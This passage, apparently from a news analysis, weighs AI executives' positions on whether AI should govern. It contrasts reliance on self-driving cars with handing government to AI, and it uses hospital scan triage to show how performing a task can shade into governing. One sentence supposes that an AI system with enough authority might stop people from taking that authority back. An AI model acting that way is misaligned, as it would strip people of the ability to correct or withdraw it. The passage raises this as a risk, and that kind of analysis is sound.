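The executives' public positions are closer than the headlines suggest. Nobody quoted here proposed that AI should govern, and Amodei's February remark about safety-critical cases is compatible with his reply if he meant tasks such as driving. Outsiders will find it harder to establish what Anthropic's employees believe, because the sources are anonymous. Amodei's charge against his rivals is easier to check, since anyone can compare how much each company lets its products do without asking a person.

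According to Mills, people who favour handing over more decisions to AI argue that once it can demonstrably prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person, keeping people in charge becomes irrational or even unethical. They cite self-driving cars. This argument applies the reliance threshold to a whole class of decisions. It is a good argument for cars, because researchers can count crashes per mile and a city can withdraw the cars if the numbers get worse. But it is a poor one for government, because nobody can rerun a decade under different laws to compare the results, and a system with enough authority might be able to stop people from taking that authority back. Amodei's appeal to legitimacy would apply even to an AI that was always right.

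The line between performing a task and governing is not always clear. An AI system that estimates each patient's chance of a clot is performing a task, and a hospital can check its estimates against scans. If the hospital has too few scanners and lets the system choose who gets scanned, the system is also deciding how to weigh a young patient's life against an old one's, and the hospital can't use scans to check whether it chose well.
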